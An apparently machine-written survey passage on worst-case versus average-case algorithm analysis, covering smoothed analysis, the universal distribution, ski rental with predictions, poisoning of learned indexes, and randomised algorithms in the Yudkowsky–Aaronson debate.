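σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4) steps

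The power of σ matters because nobody knows exactly how large the errors in real data are. If they are 100 times smaller than assumed, this bound grows 10-fold. The best earlier bound, from 2023, grows 1,000-fold, and the original one 10⁶⁰-fold. Bach and Huiberts also showed that nobody can improve the power −1/2, apart from logarithmic factors. For some programs with an enormous number of constraints, even the shortest route between two corners has about σ^(−1/2) · √d steps after noise is added, so no pivot rule can take fewer.

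Roughgarden justifies the noise assumption by arguing that every real problem comes with measurement errors and uncertainty. For example, nobody knows next month's steel price exactly. But the model does not fit practice perfectly. Most weights in a large practical linear program are exactly zero, because most products don't use most materials, and noise in every entry would replace those zeros. Commercial solvers also use different pivot rules from the ones in the proofs.

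The theorem protects against an adversary only if the noise is added after the adversary's last change to the input. Someone who uploads a linear program as a file controls every digit and can submit an exact Klee–Minty cube. The solver could add random errors itself, as some defences do with a classifier's inputs, but it would then be solving a slightly different problem. Hash tables can't do this, because changing "1234" to "1235" makes it a different key.

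### Hard problems with easy instances

For many problems, no known algorithm performs well in the worst case. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding a clique of 300 Facebook users, a group in which everyone is friends with everyone else. Checking a proposed group is quick, but no known way to find one is significantly faster than trying every group.

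P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem is slow or wrong on some inputs, but those inputs may be common or rare.

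Clustering data points around k centres to minimise their total distance to the centres is NP-hard, yet simple programs regularly find sensible groups. One explanation, which Roughgarden discusses in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (2019), is that clustering is hard only when it doesn't matter. Suppose the best grouping stays the same even if each distance is multiplied by a different factor between 1 and 2. Polynomial-time algorithms can then find that grouping under several standard measures. Pictures of cats and dogs might meet this condition. The best grouping of a shapeless cloud of points would not be stable in this way, but it would also be of little use. The condition is hard to check on a given data set, so the explanation relies on its being plausible for data with meaningful groups.

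Random data is a simpler assumption, but it can lead people to design algorithms that work only on that kind of randomness. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a group of 10,000 are friends. Each person has about 5,000 friends, with a standard deviation of 50. If 1,000 of them are then all made friends with one another, each gains about 500 friends, or ten standard deviations, so a program can find this clique by listing the 1,000 people with the most friends.

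An adversary can defeat this program by deleting about 500 of each clique member's friendships with outsiders. The clique is still complete and is now more isolated, but its members no longer have unusually many friends. Theorists call a model semi-random when an adversary can alter randomly generated data in this way. An algorithm that still works after the deletions has to find the clique itself rather than rely on a side effect of how the data was generated.

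### Hardness on average

A problem with only a few hard instances is no use to cryptographers, because a program that makes secret keys must produce a hard instance almost every time, along with a solution that only the key's owner knows. A random whole number, for example, usually has a factor that anyone can find at once, since two-thirds of whole numbers are divisible by 2 or 3. The RSA encryption system instead uses products of two large random primes.

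Leonid Levin founded the modern theory of average-case hardness in 1986, as *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) recounts. He studied problems paired with distributions over their inputs. Expected running time is an unreliable measure of "easy on average" because the same algorithm can be easy on one machine and hard on another. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on most inputs of size n and 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of them. Its expected time is about n + 1. On a slower machine that squares the number of steps, the rare inputs take 4ⁿ steps, and the expected time exceeds 2ⁿ. Levin's definition instead averages a fixed power of the running time, such as its square root, and requires that average to grow no faster than n. The algorithm is easy on both machines under this definition.

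Levin also found a tiling problem that, under a simple distribution of inputs, is as hard on average as any NP problem whose input distribution is easy to compute. The distribution has to be restricted in some way, because under the universal distribution, which favours strings with short programs, average-case complexity is about as bad as worst-case complexity.

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with what had been proved. They differ in whether hard instances exist, whether anyone can generate them and whether they are useful for cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on average.

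| World | What holds there |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but for every efficient way of generating instances, some fast algorithm solves nearly all of them |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists, so strangers can agree on a secret over an open line |

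*The Observer World* (2026) gives precise definitions of the first three worlds. In Heuristica, the distribution is chosen first, and the algorithm may depend on it. Pessiland is the worst of the five for most purposes. People there can't solve the problems they meet, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that the hard problems have too little structure for secure cryptography.

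Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP would rule out Heuristica. A natural way to prove it would be to convert any instance of an NP-complete problem (one that is NP-hard and itself in NP) into several random-looking ones, so that an algorithm that solves most random instances could be used to solve every instance. Miklós Ajtai achieved something like this in 1996 for some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, but researchers don't think those problems are NP-complete. According to *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, a conversion for NP-complete problems cannot work if it chooses all the random-looking instances in advance and uses only the algorithm's answers, unless complexity classes that most researchers think are different turn out to be the same.

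In 2018, Shuichi Hirahara overcame this barrier for a problem about the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. In 2021, Hirahara showed that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a larger class that contains NP, is easy on average, then all of them can be solved in 2^(O(n/log n)) time in the worst case. This is less than exponential time but far more than polynomial time, so the result only partly closes the gap between average and worst case.

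### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and it is met if at least one of the three has its named value. The task is to decide whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) time in the worst case. Theorists then used it to derive lower bounds for hundreds of other problems.

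In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated refutation. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial factor times

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

For large n, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, so 3-SAT has a subexponential algorithm for every input, typical or not. Researchers soon posted simpler proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one of them, an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

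Anthropic's proved bound for its subexponential 3-SAT algorithm beats the best earlier algorithms only on formulas too large for any computer to hold. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that the crossover for 3-SAT in general was at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. Majdoddin's changes reduced this to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹), which is still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

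Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. They guess values for variables until they reach a contradiction, add a condition that rules out the combination of values that caused it, and back up. The basic method takes exponentially many steps on some formulas, such as those that encode the problem of fitting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with one pigeon per hole. Even so, Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat clause learning in practice. The ellipsoid method also lost to the simplex method in practice, though by a far smaller margin.

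The refutation also gives little help with other hard problems. Fortnow points out that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, still take about 2ⁿ time, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990. In its 3-SAT form, it rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it, since their exponent eventually exceeds n^0.99 or any other power of n below 1. Many of the old lower bounds therefore still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

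P versus NP remains open. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. Fortnow still doesn't expect to live to see a proof of P ≠ NP "by man or machine", and adds that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers work well on the problems people care about. A proof would show that every polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT fails on some formulas. NP problems could still be easy on average, as in Impagliazzo's Heuristica, and cryptographers would still have no proof that the instances they generate are hard.

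## Designing for an unknown input distribution

Locality of reference, measurement error and well-separated clusters help only a designer who knows the data has them. Someone writing a standard sorting routine doesn't know this, because the routine must sort whatever data its users supply. *Can noise have power?*, a discussion on the forum Less Wrong, reprints an exchange on this problem between the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who knows the distribution should design for it, and that planning for the worst case makes little sense when no adversary chooses the inputs. Aaronson replied that a programmer normally has "only the foggiest idea of what a typical input is going to be".

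Aaronson prefers not to assume any input distribution, even if avoiding the assumption requires the program to make random choices. A designer who does assume a distribution needs a reason to choose it over others.

### Treating all inputs as equally likely

The uniform distribution gives every input of a given size the same probability. Using it means assuming that inputs have almost no pattern, even though it looks neutral.

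The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. More generally, fewer than one string of length n in every 2ᶜ has a program shorter than n − c bits, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ such programs and each prints at most one string (Li and Vitányi, 1997, *Average-Case Analysis Using Kolmogorov Complexity*). With c = 20, fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. Real files are very different, and compression software routinely halves the size of text and logs.

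The slow inputs for quicksort have a pattern. Specifying an arbitrary order of 1,000 items takes about 8,530 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000!). When quicksort pivots on the first item, specifying one of its slowest orders takes only 999 bits, one for each choice between the smallest and the largest remaining item.

*Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* (Li and Vitányi, 1992) explains why an algorithm with a low average running time on uniformly random inputs can be slow only on inputs that have some pattern. The slow inputs must be a small minority, so one can describe any of them briefly by its place in a list of the slow ones, and an input with no pattern has no such short description. Nearly all the inputs in the uniform average are patternless, so it gives little weight to the sorted lists that are common in practice.

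### Favouring simple inputs

An obvious correction is to give simple inputs more probability. The universal distribution does this by setting

m(x) = 2^(−K(x))

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, measured with programs none of which is the beginning of another. (This restriction keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1.) If the shortest program for one string is 10 bits shorter than the shortest program for another, the first string is 1,024 times as likely. Ray Solomonoff introduced the idea in 1964 to predict how a sequence continues when one knows nothing else about its source.

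Li and Vitányi proved that under this distribution the average case is about as bad as the worst case, for every algorithm that always halts. Let t(x) be the algorithm's running time on input x, T(n) its worst-case time on inputs of length n, and M(n) the total probability that m gives to those inputs. The average time at length n is

avg(n) = (sum of m(x) · t(x) over all x of length n) / M(n)

and the theorem is that, for some constant c > 0 that depends on the algorithm but not on n,

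c · T(n) ≤ avg(n) ≤ T(n)

The right-hand side holds because an average can't exceed the maximum. The left-hand side holds because one of the slowest inputs, w(n), has a short description, however complicated it looks: "the first input of length n on which this algorithm is slowest." A program can produce w(n) by running the algorithm on every input of length n and printing the first of the slowest. Only the number n changes as the inputs grow, so w(n) stays simple and keeps a substantial share of the probability.

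To make this exact, the proof uses a property called domination. Leonid Levin showed that m is the same, up to a constant factor, as a weighted mixture of all distributions P that a program can approximate from below. The weight of P in the mixture is 2^(−K(P)), where K(P) is the length of the shortest program for P. No term in the mixture is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

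m(x) ≥ 2^(−K(P)) · P(x)

(This leaves out the constant factor, which is the same for all x and P.)

Now choose a P that suits the argument. For each length n, take all the probability M(n) and put it on w(n), so that P(w(n)) = M(n) and every other input of that length gets zero. A program can approximate this P from below, because it can approximate m and find w(n). Domination then gives

m(w(n)) ≥ 2^(−K(P)) · M(n)

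so w(n) has at least a fraction 2^(−K(P)) of the probability at its length. The average is at least what this one input contributes:

avg(n) ≥ m(w(n)) · T(n) / M(n) ≥ 2^(−K(P)) · T(n)

This proves the theorem, with c = 2^(−K(P)). The same argument works for memory use.

A commenter in *Can noise have power?* independently found nearly the same argument, but also counted the roughly log n bits needed to state the length of w(n), which weakens the bound by a factor of n. For quicksort, the bound would be only n²/n = n, which is less than the ordinary average. Li and Vitányi avoid this loss by comparing w(n) only with inputs of the same length.

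Under the universal distribution, first-item quicksort takes quadratic time on average. If some algorithm solved an NP-complete problem in polynomial time on average under this distribution, its worst-case time would also be polynomial, and P would equal NP. This doesn't rule out Heuristica, Impagliazzo's world in which NP problems are hard only on rare instances, because that world concerns distributions that someone can generate efficiently.

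### How much the theorem tells a designer

Li and Vitányi regard their result as a practical warning. They argue that real inputs come from computable processes, whose probabilities are close to m, so an average under m is more meaningful than a uniform one. In their precise statement, if x is a sample from a computable distribution P, then

m(x)/k ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(K(P)) · m(x)

with probability at least 1 − 1/k, again up to a constant factor. But the uniform distribution is computable too, so it is also close to m in this sense, and quicksort is fast under it. The two distributions roughly agree on nearly everything that a uniform source produces. They disagree about sorted lists, which such a source almost never produces, and these account for the difference in cost. The better argument for the warning is that people really do sort sorted lists.

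The constant c is another weakness, because it halves with every extra bit in the description. Suppose a version of quicksort makes n²/2 comparisons in the worst case and K(P) is 20 bits. Then w(n) has about a millionth of the probability, and its contribution exceeds quicksort's usual average only for lists of more than about 76 million items. If K(P) is 100 bits, the list needs more than 10³² items. A general description has to include the algorithm's code, which takes thousands of bits for a library routine. First-item quicksort is an exception because "the numbers in order" is enough to describe its worst case. As Li and Vitányi note, the average comes closest to the worst case when the bad inputs are easy to describe.

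Nobody can compute the average either. Running more programs for longer gives better lower estimates of m(x), but there is no general way to tell how close an estimate is. Kobayashi (1993), in *On Malign Input Distributions for Algorithms*, finds it hard to imagine a real situation that generates inputs with these probabilities.

The main obstacle is time, because computing w(n) from its short description means running the algorithm on all 2ⁿ inputs of length n. For 100-bit inputs that is more than 10³⁰ runs, too many for any measuring instrument, business or attacker. In *The Complexity of Malign Ensembles*, Miltersen (1990) calls a distribution malign for a class of algorithms if it makes the average time of each one as bad as its worst case. Miltersen proved that no distribution whose probabilities a program can compute in polynomial time is malign for all algorithms that take more than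 linear time. Antunes (2002), in *Useful Information*, adds to this result the condition that the probabilities must not fall too fast as inputs get longer. Miltersen also constructed a distribution, computable in exponential time, that is malign for every polynomial-time algorithm.

Producing an input can be easier than computing its probability, however, and a real source only has to produce it. Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, studied a version of m that counts only programs that finish within a polynomial time limit. A source can imitate it by choosing a program at random, running it for a limited time and sending out whatever it prints. Under an assumption about circuit size that Antunes and Fortnow consider reasonable, this version dominates every distribution that a polynomial-time source can produce, up to a polynomial factor. They concluded that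 a problem is easy on average for all such sources exactly when, for every polynomial p, some algorithm solves it on each input x in time

2^(O(Kᵖ(x) − K(x) + log |x|))

Here |x| is the length of x, and Kᵖ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within p(|x|) steps. If the shortest program for x is also fast, the first two terms cancel and the time limit is polynomial. The limit can be exponential only if x has a short description but takes very long to compute from it, as w(n) generally does.

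So a designer has most reason to worry about bad inputs that are both simple and quick to produce. Sorted lists are one example, and McIlroy's lists, which take only quadratic time to produce, are another. Antunes and Fortnow's theory doesn't account for either, though, because it treats all polynomial running times alike, including n² and n log n.

### Trusting a prediction up to a limit

A designer can predict the input from past data instead of assuming a distribution, and can limit the loss if the prediction is wrong. The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, without knowing how many days the trip will last. A skier who knew the length of the trip would pay $1 for each day or $100, whichever is less.

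The break-even rule uses no prediction. The skier rents for 99 days and buys on day 100, for a total of at most 199. The total is never more than twice the lowest possible cost, and no deterministic rule has a better guarantee.

A skier who simply trusts the prediction would buy on the first day if it is 100 days or more, and otherwise never buy. This is optimal when the prediction is right, but the loss has no limit when it is wrong. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, revised from a 2018 conference paper) proposes a compromise with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The skier buys on day λb if the prediction is at least the price b, and otherwise on day b/λ (both rounded up). With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, these are days 50 and 200.

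| Predicted days | Actual days | Best possible cost | Blind trust | Break-even rule | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 199 | 149 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 149 |
| 150 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 199 | 299 |

When the prediction is right, the compromise costs at most 1 + λ = 1.5 times the optimum. When it is wrong, the cost is at most 1 + 1/λ = 3 times the optimum, and the second and last rows of the table come very close to that. Small errors do less harm. If the prediction is off by η days, the ratio is also at most

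(1 + λ) + η / ((1 − λ) · optimum)

For example, someone who expects 100 days and skis for 90 pays 149, or 1.66 times the optimum, and the formula allows 1.72.

Lowering λ to 0.1 improves the guarantee for a correct prediction to 1.1 but weakens the guarantee for a wrong one to 11. At λ = 1 the prediction has no effect, and the rule is the break-even rule again. Kim and Fan (2026) report in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* that several groups have proved these trade-offs optimal, one of them in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020). Any better guarantee for correct predictions therefore requires a weaker one for wrong predictions. The designer still has to choose λ, and a sensible choice depends on how often the predictor fails, which may be as hard to know as the input distribution.

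Kim and Fan use a predicted distribution instead of a single number. In one of their examples, skis cost 1 per day to rent and 3 to buy, and the trip lasts one day with probability 0.8 and five days with probability 0.2. Buying at once costs 3, and never buying costs 1.8 on average. Renting for one day and buying on the second costs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 on average. Blindly following a single predicted trip length would lead to one of the first two strategies, which both cost more.

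Their "clamp policy" finds the best buying day for the predicted distribution, then moves it into the range from λb to b/λ if it falls outside. For b = 100 and λ = 0.5, the cost is at most 2.99 times the optimum however long the trip lasts, even if someone chose the prediction to mislead. In experiments with several kinds of predicted distribution, the policy did roughly 5–20% better than adapted versions of Kumar and colleagues' rules when the prediction was right. According to Kim and Fan, a 2025 analysis by Besbes and colleagues required a known limit on the prediction's error. Cui and Dinitz removed that requirement in 2026 but still assumed that the actual number of days comes from some true distribution.

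### Poisoning a learned index

A database faces a similar choice when it needs to find a record by its key, such as a customer number. The usual structure, a B+-tree, finds one of n keys in about log n steps, whatever the keys are. A learned index instead fits a formula that predicts a key's position in the sorted list, then searches near that position. If the keys are 10, 20, 30 and so on, dividing by 10 gives the exact position, and one linear formula replaces the whole tree. The saving depends on the distribution of the keys, so someone who can add keys can attack the index. Each added key also shifts every larger key by one position.

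In *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*, Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020) carried out the first such "poisoning" attacks. They used an index that divides the keys into groups and fits a line to each. On artificial data, their attack raised the mean squared error of the whole index up to 300-fold and that of single lines up to 3,000-fold. On 5,300 real salaries from Miami-Dade County, the error of the whole index rose 4- to 24-fold. These figures exaggerate the damage because the errors are squared. Adding 10% more keys to the salary data tripled the average distance between the predicted and true positions. They couldn't measure lookup times because the original system's code was not public.

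The PGM-index, a newer design, covers the keys with as few straight segments as possible while keeping every prediction within ε places of the key's true position. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, attacked it by packing runs of consecutive keys into small gaps. Positions then rise steeply in those gaps, and a line that fits the keys on one side of a gap soon misses those on the other by more than ε. The attacker knows all the keys and ε, and adds the new keys before the database builds the index.

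With ε = 128 and 10% more keys, the results on two benchmark data sets were:

| Data set | Index | Size after attack | Growth in size | Lookup time after attack | Growth in lookup time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YCSB | PGM-index | 1.2 MB | 120× | 0.79 μs | 1.22× |
| YCSB | B+-tree | 15.6 MB | 1.10× | 0.80 μs | 1.00× |
| Amzn | PGM-index | 10.5 MB | 2.50× | 0.96 μs | 1.20× |
| Amzn | B+-tree | 62.3 MB | 1.10× | 0.95 μs | 0.99× |

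The 120-fold growth on YCSB is due more to how well the index had compressed the original data than to the strength of the attack. The number of segments rose from 663 to about 79,800. On Longlat, a geographic dataset with the same number of keys, it rose only 2.4-fold, from 58,100 to 138,000. In both cases, 20 million added keys produced about 80,000 extra segments, or one for every 250 keys.

Before the attack, the PGM-index on YCSB was more than a thousand times smaller than the B+-tree and nearly 20% faster. After it, the index was still 13 times smaller but only about as fast. Sato and colleagues point out that the PGM-index has a proven worst-case guarantee relative to B+-trees, but that people choose it because it usually does far better. As with the capped ski-rental rule, the guarantee limits how badly the index can do but doesn't preserve its usual advantage. Larger values of ε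 make the index more compact but also more sensitive to the attack. With ε = 16, the same attack on YCSB increased the number of segments only 11.6-fold.

Random keys did far less harm than chosen ones, at most doubling the size of the PGM-index on the real data sets. Sato and colleagues also calculated upper limits on the number of segments that any attack with the same number of keys could produce, and these were at most 1.92 times the number their own attack produced.

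Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, tested ALEX, a learned index that reorganises itself as keys arrive. Poisoning the data before building the index slowed lookups by at most 3%, although these tests used no more than 100,000 keys, compared with at least 200 million in the PGM experiments. Adding keys while the index was running slowed lookups by up to 2.8 times. By the end, randomly chosen keys had often done as much damage as keys chosen with knowledge of the index's internal structure. Jue did not run this second test on a B-tree, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown is specific to learned indexes. Jue also warns that ordinary growth in skewed data can resemble an attack, so the index could slow down without an attacker.

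## Whether random choices protect an algorithm

A ski-rental rule or a learned index relies on a prediction about its inputs, but Aaronson's alternative, a program that makes random choices, does not. The probabilities come from the program's own choices, so its expected running time can be low on every input, including any that an attacker would pick. The short proofs of this for quicksort and hash tables assume that the inputs do not depend on the program's random choices. Much of a dispute that began in 2008 is about whether that assumption is fair.

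### The same average for every list

Take any list of n distinct items and let quicksort pick each pivot at random from the current sublist. The proof for lists in random order relied on one fact about chance: the items ranked from i to j are all equally likely to be the first pivot from that range. Random pivots make this true whatever the order of the list, so again

P(the program compares i and j) = 2 / (j − i + 1)

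The expected total is the sum of these chances over all pairs. Expectations add up in this way even when the events depend on one another. Since n − d pairs have ranks that differ by d,

E[comparisons] = sum over d from 1 to n − 1 of (n − d) · 2/(d + 1) = 2(n + 1)Hₙ − 4n

Quicksort with random pivots therefore takes 7.4 comparisons on average to sort five items, whatever their initial order. If the pivot is always the first item, quicksort takes 10 comparisons when the items are already sorted and 6 when they are in the order 4, 2, 1, 3, 5.

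The worst case still exists, and it is exactly as unlikely as it was when the first-item rule was applied to a randomly ordered list. However, an attacker can choose the order of a list but not the program's random numbers.

The items do have to be distinct. If all thousand are equal and the program sends items equal to the pivot to the high side, each round removes only the pivot, and the total is 499,500 comparisons whatever the random numbers are. Breaking ties by position in the original list solves this, since no two items then compare as equal.

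### Collisions under a random hash function

Universal hashing protects a hash table in a similar way. Suppose that any two different keys share a slot with probability at most ε when the program draws its hash function h at random. Fix n keys first, then draw h. The expected number of other keys in the slot of a key x is

sum over y ≠ x of P(h(x) = h(y)) ≤ (n − 1)ε

With 100,000 keys and ε = 1/100,000, this is less than one. Each pair of keys requires at most one comparison during insertion, so inserting all the keys takes at most n(n − 1)ε/2 comparisons on average, or about 50,000.

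The multiply-and-add family that Crosby and Wallach used satisfies the condition. Take keys of k bytes, a prime p of at least 257, and secret numbers a₁, …, aₖ and c, each drawn at random from 0 to p − 1:

h(x) = (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₖxₖ + c) mod p

Two different keys x and y differ in some byte, say the first. They collide exactly when

a₁(x₁ − y₁) ≡ −[a₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + aₖ(xₖ − yₖ)] (mod p)

Once the other secrets are chosen, the right-hand side is a fixed number. Because p is prime and x₁ − y₁ is not a multiple of it, exactly one of the p possible values of a₁ solves the equation, so the chance of a collision is 1/p. For the keys "ab" and "ba", whose character codes are 97 and 98 in opposite orders, the equation reduces to a₁ = a₂. With p = 257, the chance of that is 1 in 257.

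The prime is essential because a random multiplier sends any nonzero difference to every possible value equally often modulo a prime, but not modulo a power of two. This is why multiply-and-add failed for V8.

The guarantee is weaker for the longest chain than for the average one. A chain of 1,000 keys contains 499,500 colliding pairs, and the expected number of colliding pairs in the whole table is at most 50,000. The proof therefore shows only that the probability of a chain that long is at most about one in ten.

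### Yao's minimax principle

A randomised algorithm is a lottery over deterministic ones, because once the program has its random bits, nothing else about its behaviour is left to chance. In 1977 Andrew Yao used this fact to apply John von Neumann's minimax theorem, from game theory, to algorithms. For finite sets of inputs and deterministic algorithms, it gives

min over R of max over z of E[cost(R, z)] = max over D of min over A of E[cost(A, z)], with z drawn from D on the right

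On the left, the designer first chooses a lottery R, and the adversary then chooses the worst input z for it. On the right, the adversary first chooses a distribution D, and the designer then chooses the best deterministic algorithm A for it.

The left side can't be smaller than the right. For any R and D, the cost of R on its worst input is at least its average cost over D. That average is also an average over the deterministic algorithms in the lottery, so it is at least the best one's average cost over D. Von Neumann's theorem proves that the two sides are equal.

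Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player scores 1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and −1 for a win, so lower scores are better. A player who always plays rock scores 1 per round once the opponent notices. Randomly playing rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each still averages 0.25 against an opponent who always plays paper. Playing each move at random a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent. If the opponent plays this way instead, every deterministic player also averages exactly 0, so both sides of Yao's equation are 0.

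Random choices protect an algorithm only as long as an adversary can't predict them. A commenter in *Can noise have power?* recalls a rock-paper-scissors contest for programs in which one entry worked out the state of the random number generator and played whatever would beat the move it would produce next.

Theorists mostly use Yao's principle to prove limits on randomised algorithms. A deterministic comparison sort must distinguish 1,000! possible orders of a thousand items using yes-or-no answers, so it needs at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530, comparisons on average when the items are in random order. By Yao's principle, no randomised comparison sort can guarantee a lower expected number of comparisons on every list. Quicksort with random pivots averages 10,986 comparisons, which is within 29% of that limit.

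### Counting ones by sampling

Sorting does not need randomness, since merge sort takes n log n time on every list. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), Aaronson gave an example in which randomness provably helps. Either a third or two-thirds of n bits are ones, and a program has to find out which by looking at bits one at a time, in any order.

A deterministic program may need to read 2n/3 + 1 bits, which is 2,000,001 bits for a string of three million. An adversary who knows which bits the program will read can make the first 2n/3 half ones and half zeros. The whole string is then one-third ones if the remaining n/3 bits are all zeros, and two-thirds ones if they are all ones. The program must read one more bit to tell these cases apart.

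A randomised program looks at k random positions and goes with the majority. It errs only if the share of ones in its sample is off by at least 1/6, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such deviations, gives

P(error) ≤ e^(−2k(1/6)²) = e^(−k/18)

With k = 249, the chance of error is below one in a million. The bound does not depend on the length n, so 249 looks are enough whether there are three million bits or three trillion.

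One commenter objected that Aaronson had changed the goal, because the random program, unlike the deterministic one, has a small chance of being wrong. Aaronson answered with a problem in which both are always right. Exactly n/4 of the bits are ones, all in the same half of the string, and the program must determine which half. A deterministic program may read n/4 zeros in a row without ruling out either half, so it may need to read n/4 + 1 bits. A program that reads random positions has a 1/4 chance of finding a one each time, and can stop as soon as it does. It needs four reads on average, whatever the string. For a million bits, the deterministic program may need 250,001 reads, while the chance that the random program needs more than 100 is about 3 in 10¹³.

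The commenter still objected that, with enough bad luck, the random program could look at half the string and learn nothing, so in the worst case it does worse than the deterministic one. That is true, and whether it matters depends on whether bad luck should count the same as a bad input.

### What Yudkowsky and Aaronson agree on

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that randomness can't be a source of performance. *Worse Than Random* (2008) illustrates this with a lock that has 160,000 combinations. A program that tries 0-0-0-0 over and over will almost certainly never open it, while one that tries random combinations needs 160,000 attempts on average. But a program that tries every combination once, in order, needs only about 80,000 on average and never more than 160,000. Randomness helped only because the original program was worse than random, and anyone who noticed that could have fixed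 it directly.

Yudkowsky concludes from such cases that anyone who knows enough to see that a deterministic algorithm is unusually bad should be able to use that knowledge to build a deterministic one that beats the random version. He allows exceptions for intelligent opponents and for cases where using the knowledge would take too much computing time. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* recounts a similar, earlier view from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that for every randomised method there is a nonrandomised one that performs better "but requires more thought".

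Aaronson accepts the mathematical core of this. If the input distribution is fixed, a randomised algorithm's expected performance is an average over its deterministic versions, one for each setting of the random bits, so the best of those versions does at least as well as the randomised algorithm.

Quicksort shows that this is true, but only within limits. Suppose again that every list has a thousand items, and that one list in ten arrives sorted while the rest are in random order. With random pivots, quicksort makes 10,986 comparisons on average. With the middle-item rule, it makes 7,987 on the sorted lists and an average of 10,986 on the others, or about 10,690 overall, which is 3% fewer. If the lists later come from someone who has read the code, the middle-item rule can need 499,500 comparisons, while random pivots still average 10,986.

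Yudkowsky and Aaronson disagree about the next premise, that the designer has a distribution worth relying on. Yudkowsky holds that any environment a program can't treat as effectively random probably has enough structure to be worth exploiting. Aaronson answers that knowing the distribution is "an enormous 'once'", and that he won't treat the world's problems as unpredictable in the same way as random bits he has generated himself. A designer can know the distribution of the program's own random bits exactly, because the designer chose it.

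Yudkowsky and Aaronson also disagree about wording. Yudkowsky wanted to replace "in the worst case" with a phrase about a superintelligent adversary who can read everything in the program except the bits "designated 'random'". Aaronson agreed that theorists assume exactly this and called his field "mathematicized paranoia". But he makes the assumption because he doesn't know the distribution of inputs, not because he believes such an adversary exists.

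### Sixteen experts and ten mistakes

Yudkowsky's test case is the weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1989. Each of n experts starts with weight 1. In each round, the experts answer a yes-or-no question, and the algorithm gives the answer with more total weight behind it. After the correct answer is revealed, the algorithm halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

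Suppose the best expert makes at most m mistakes, so that its final weight is at least (1/2)ᵐ. Whenever the algorithm errs, at least half the total weight was on the wrong answer, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total is therefore at most n(3/4)ᴹ. It can't be less than the best expert's weight alone, so

(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n(3/4)ᴹ, which gives M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n)

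The randomised version keeps the same weights but answers "yes" with a probability equal to the share of weight behind "yes". If a fraction F of the weight is wrong in some round, the algorithm errs with probability F and the total weight shrinks by the factor 1 − F/2. Multiplying these factors and using the fact that ln(1 − F/2) ≤ −F/2 gives

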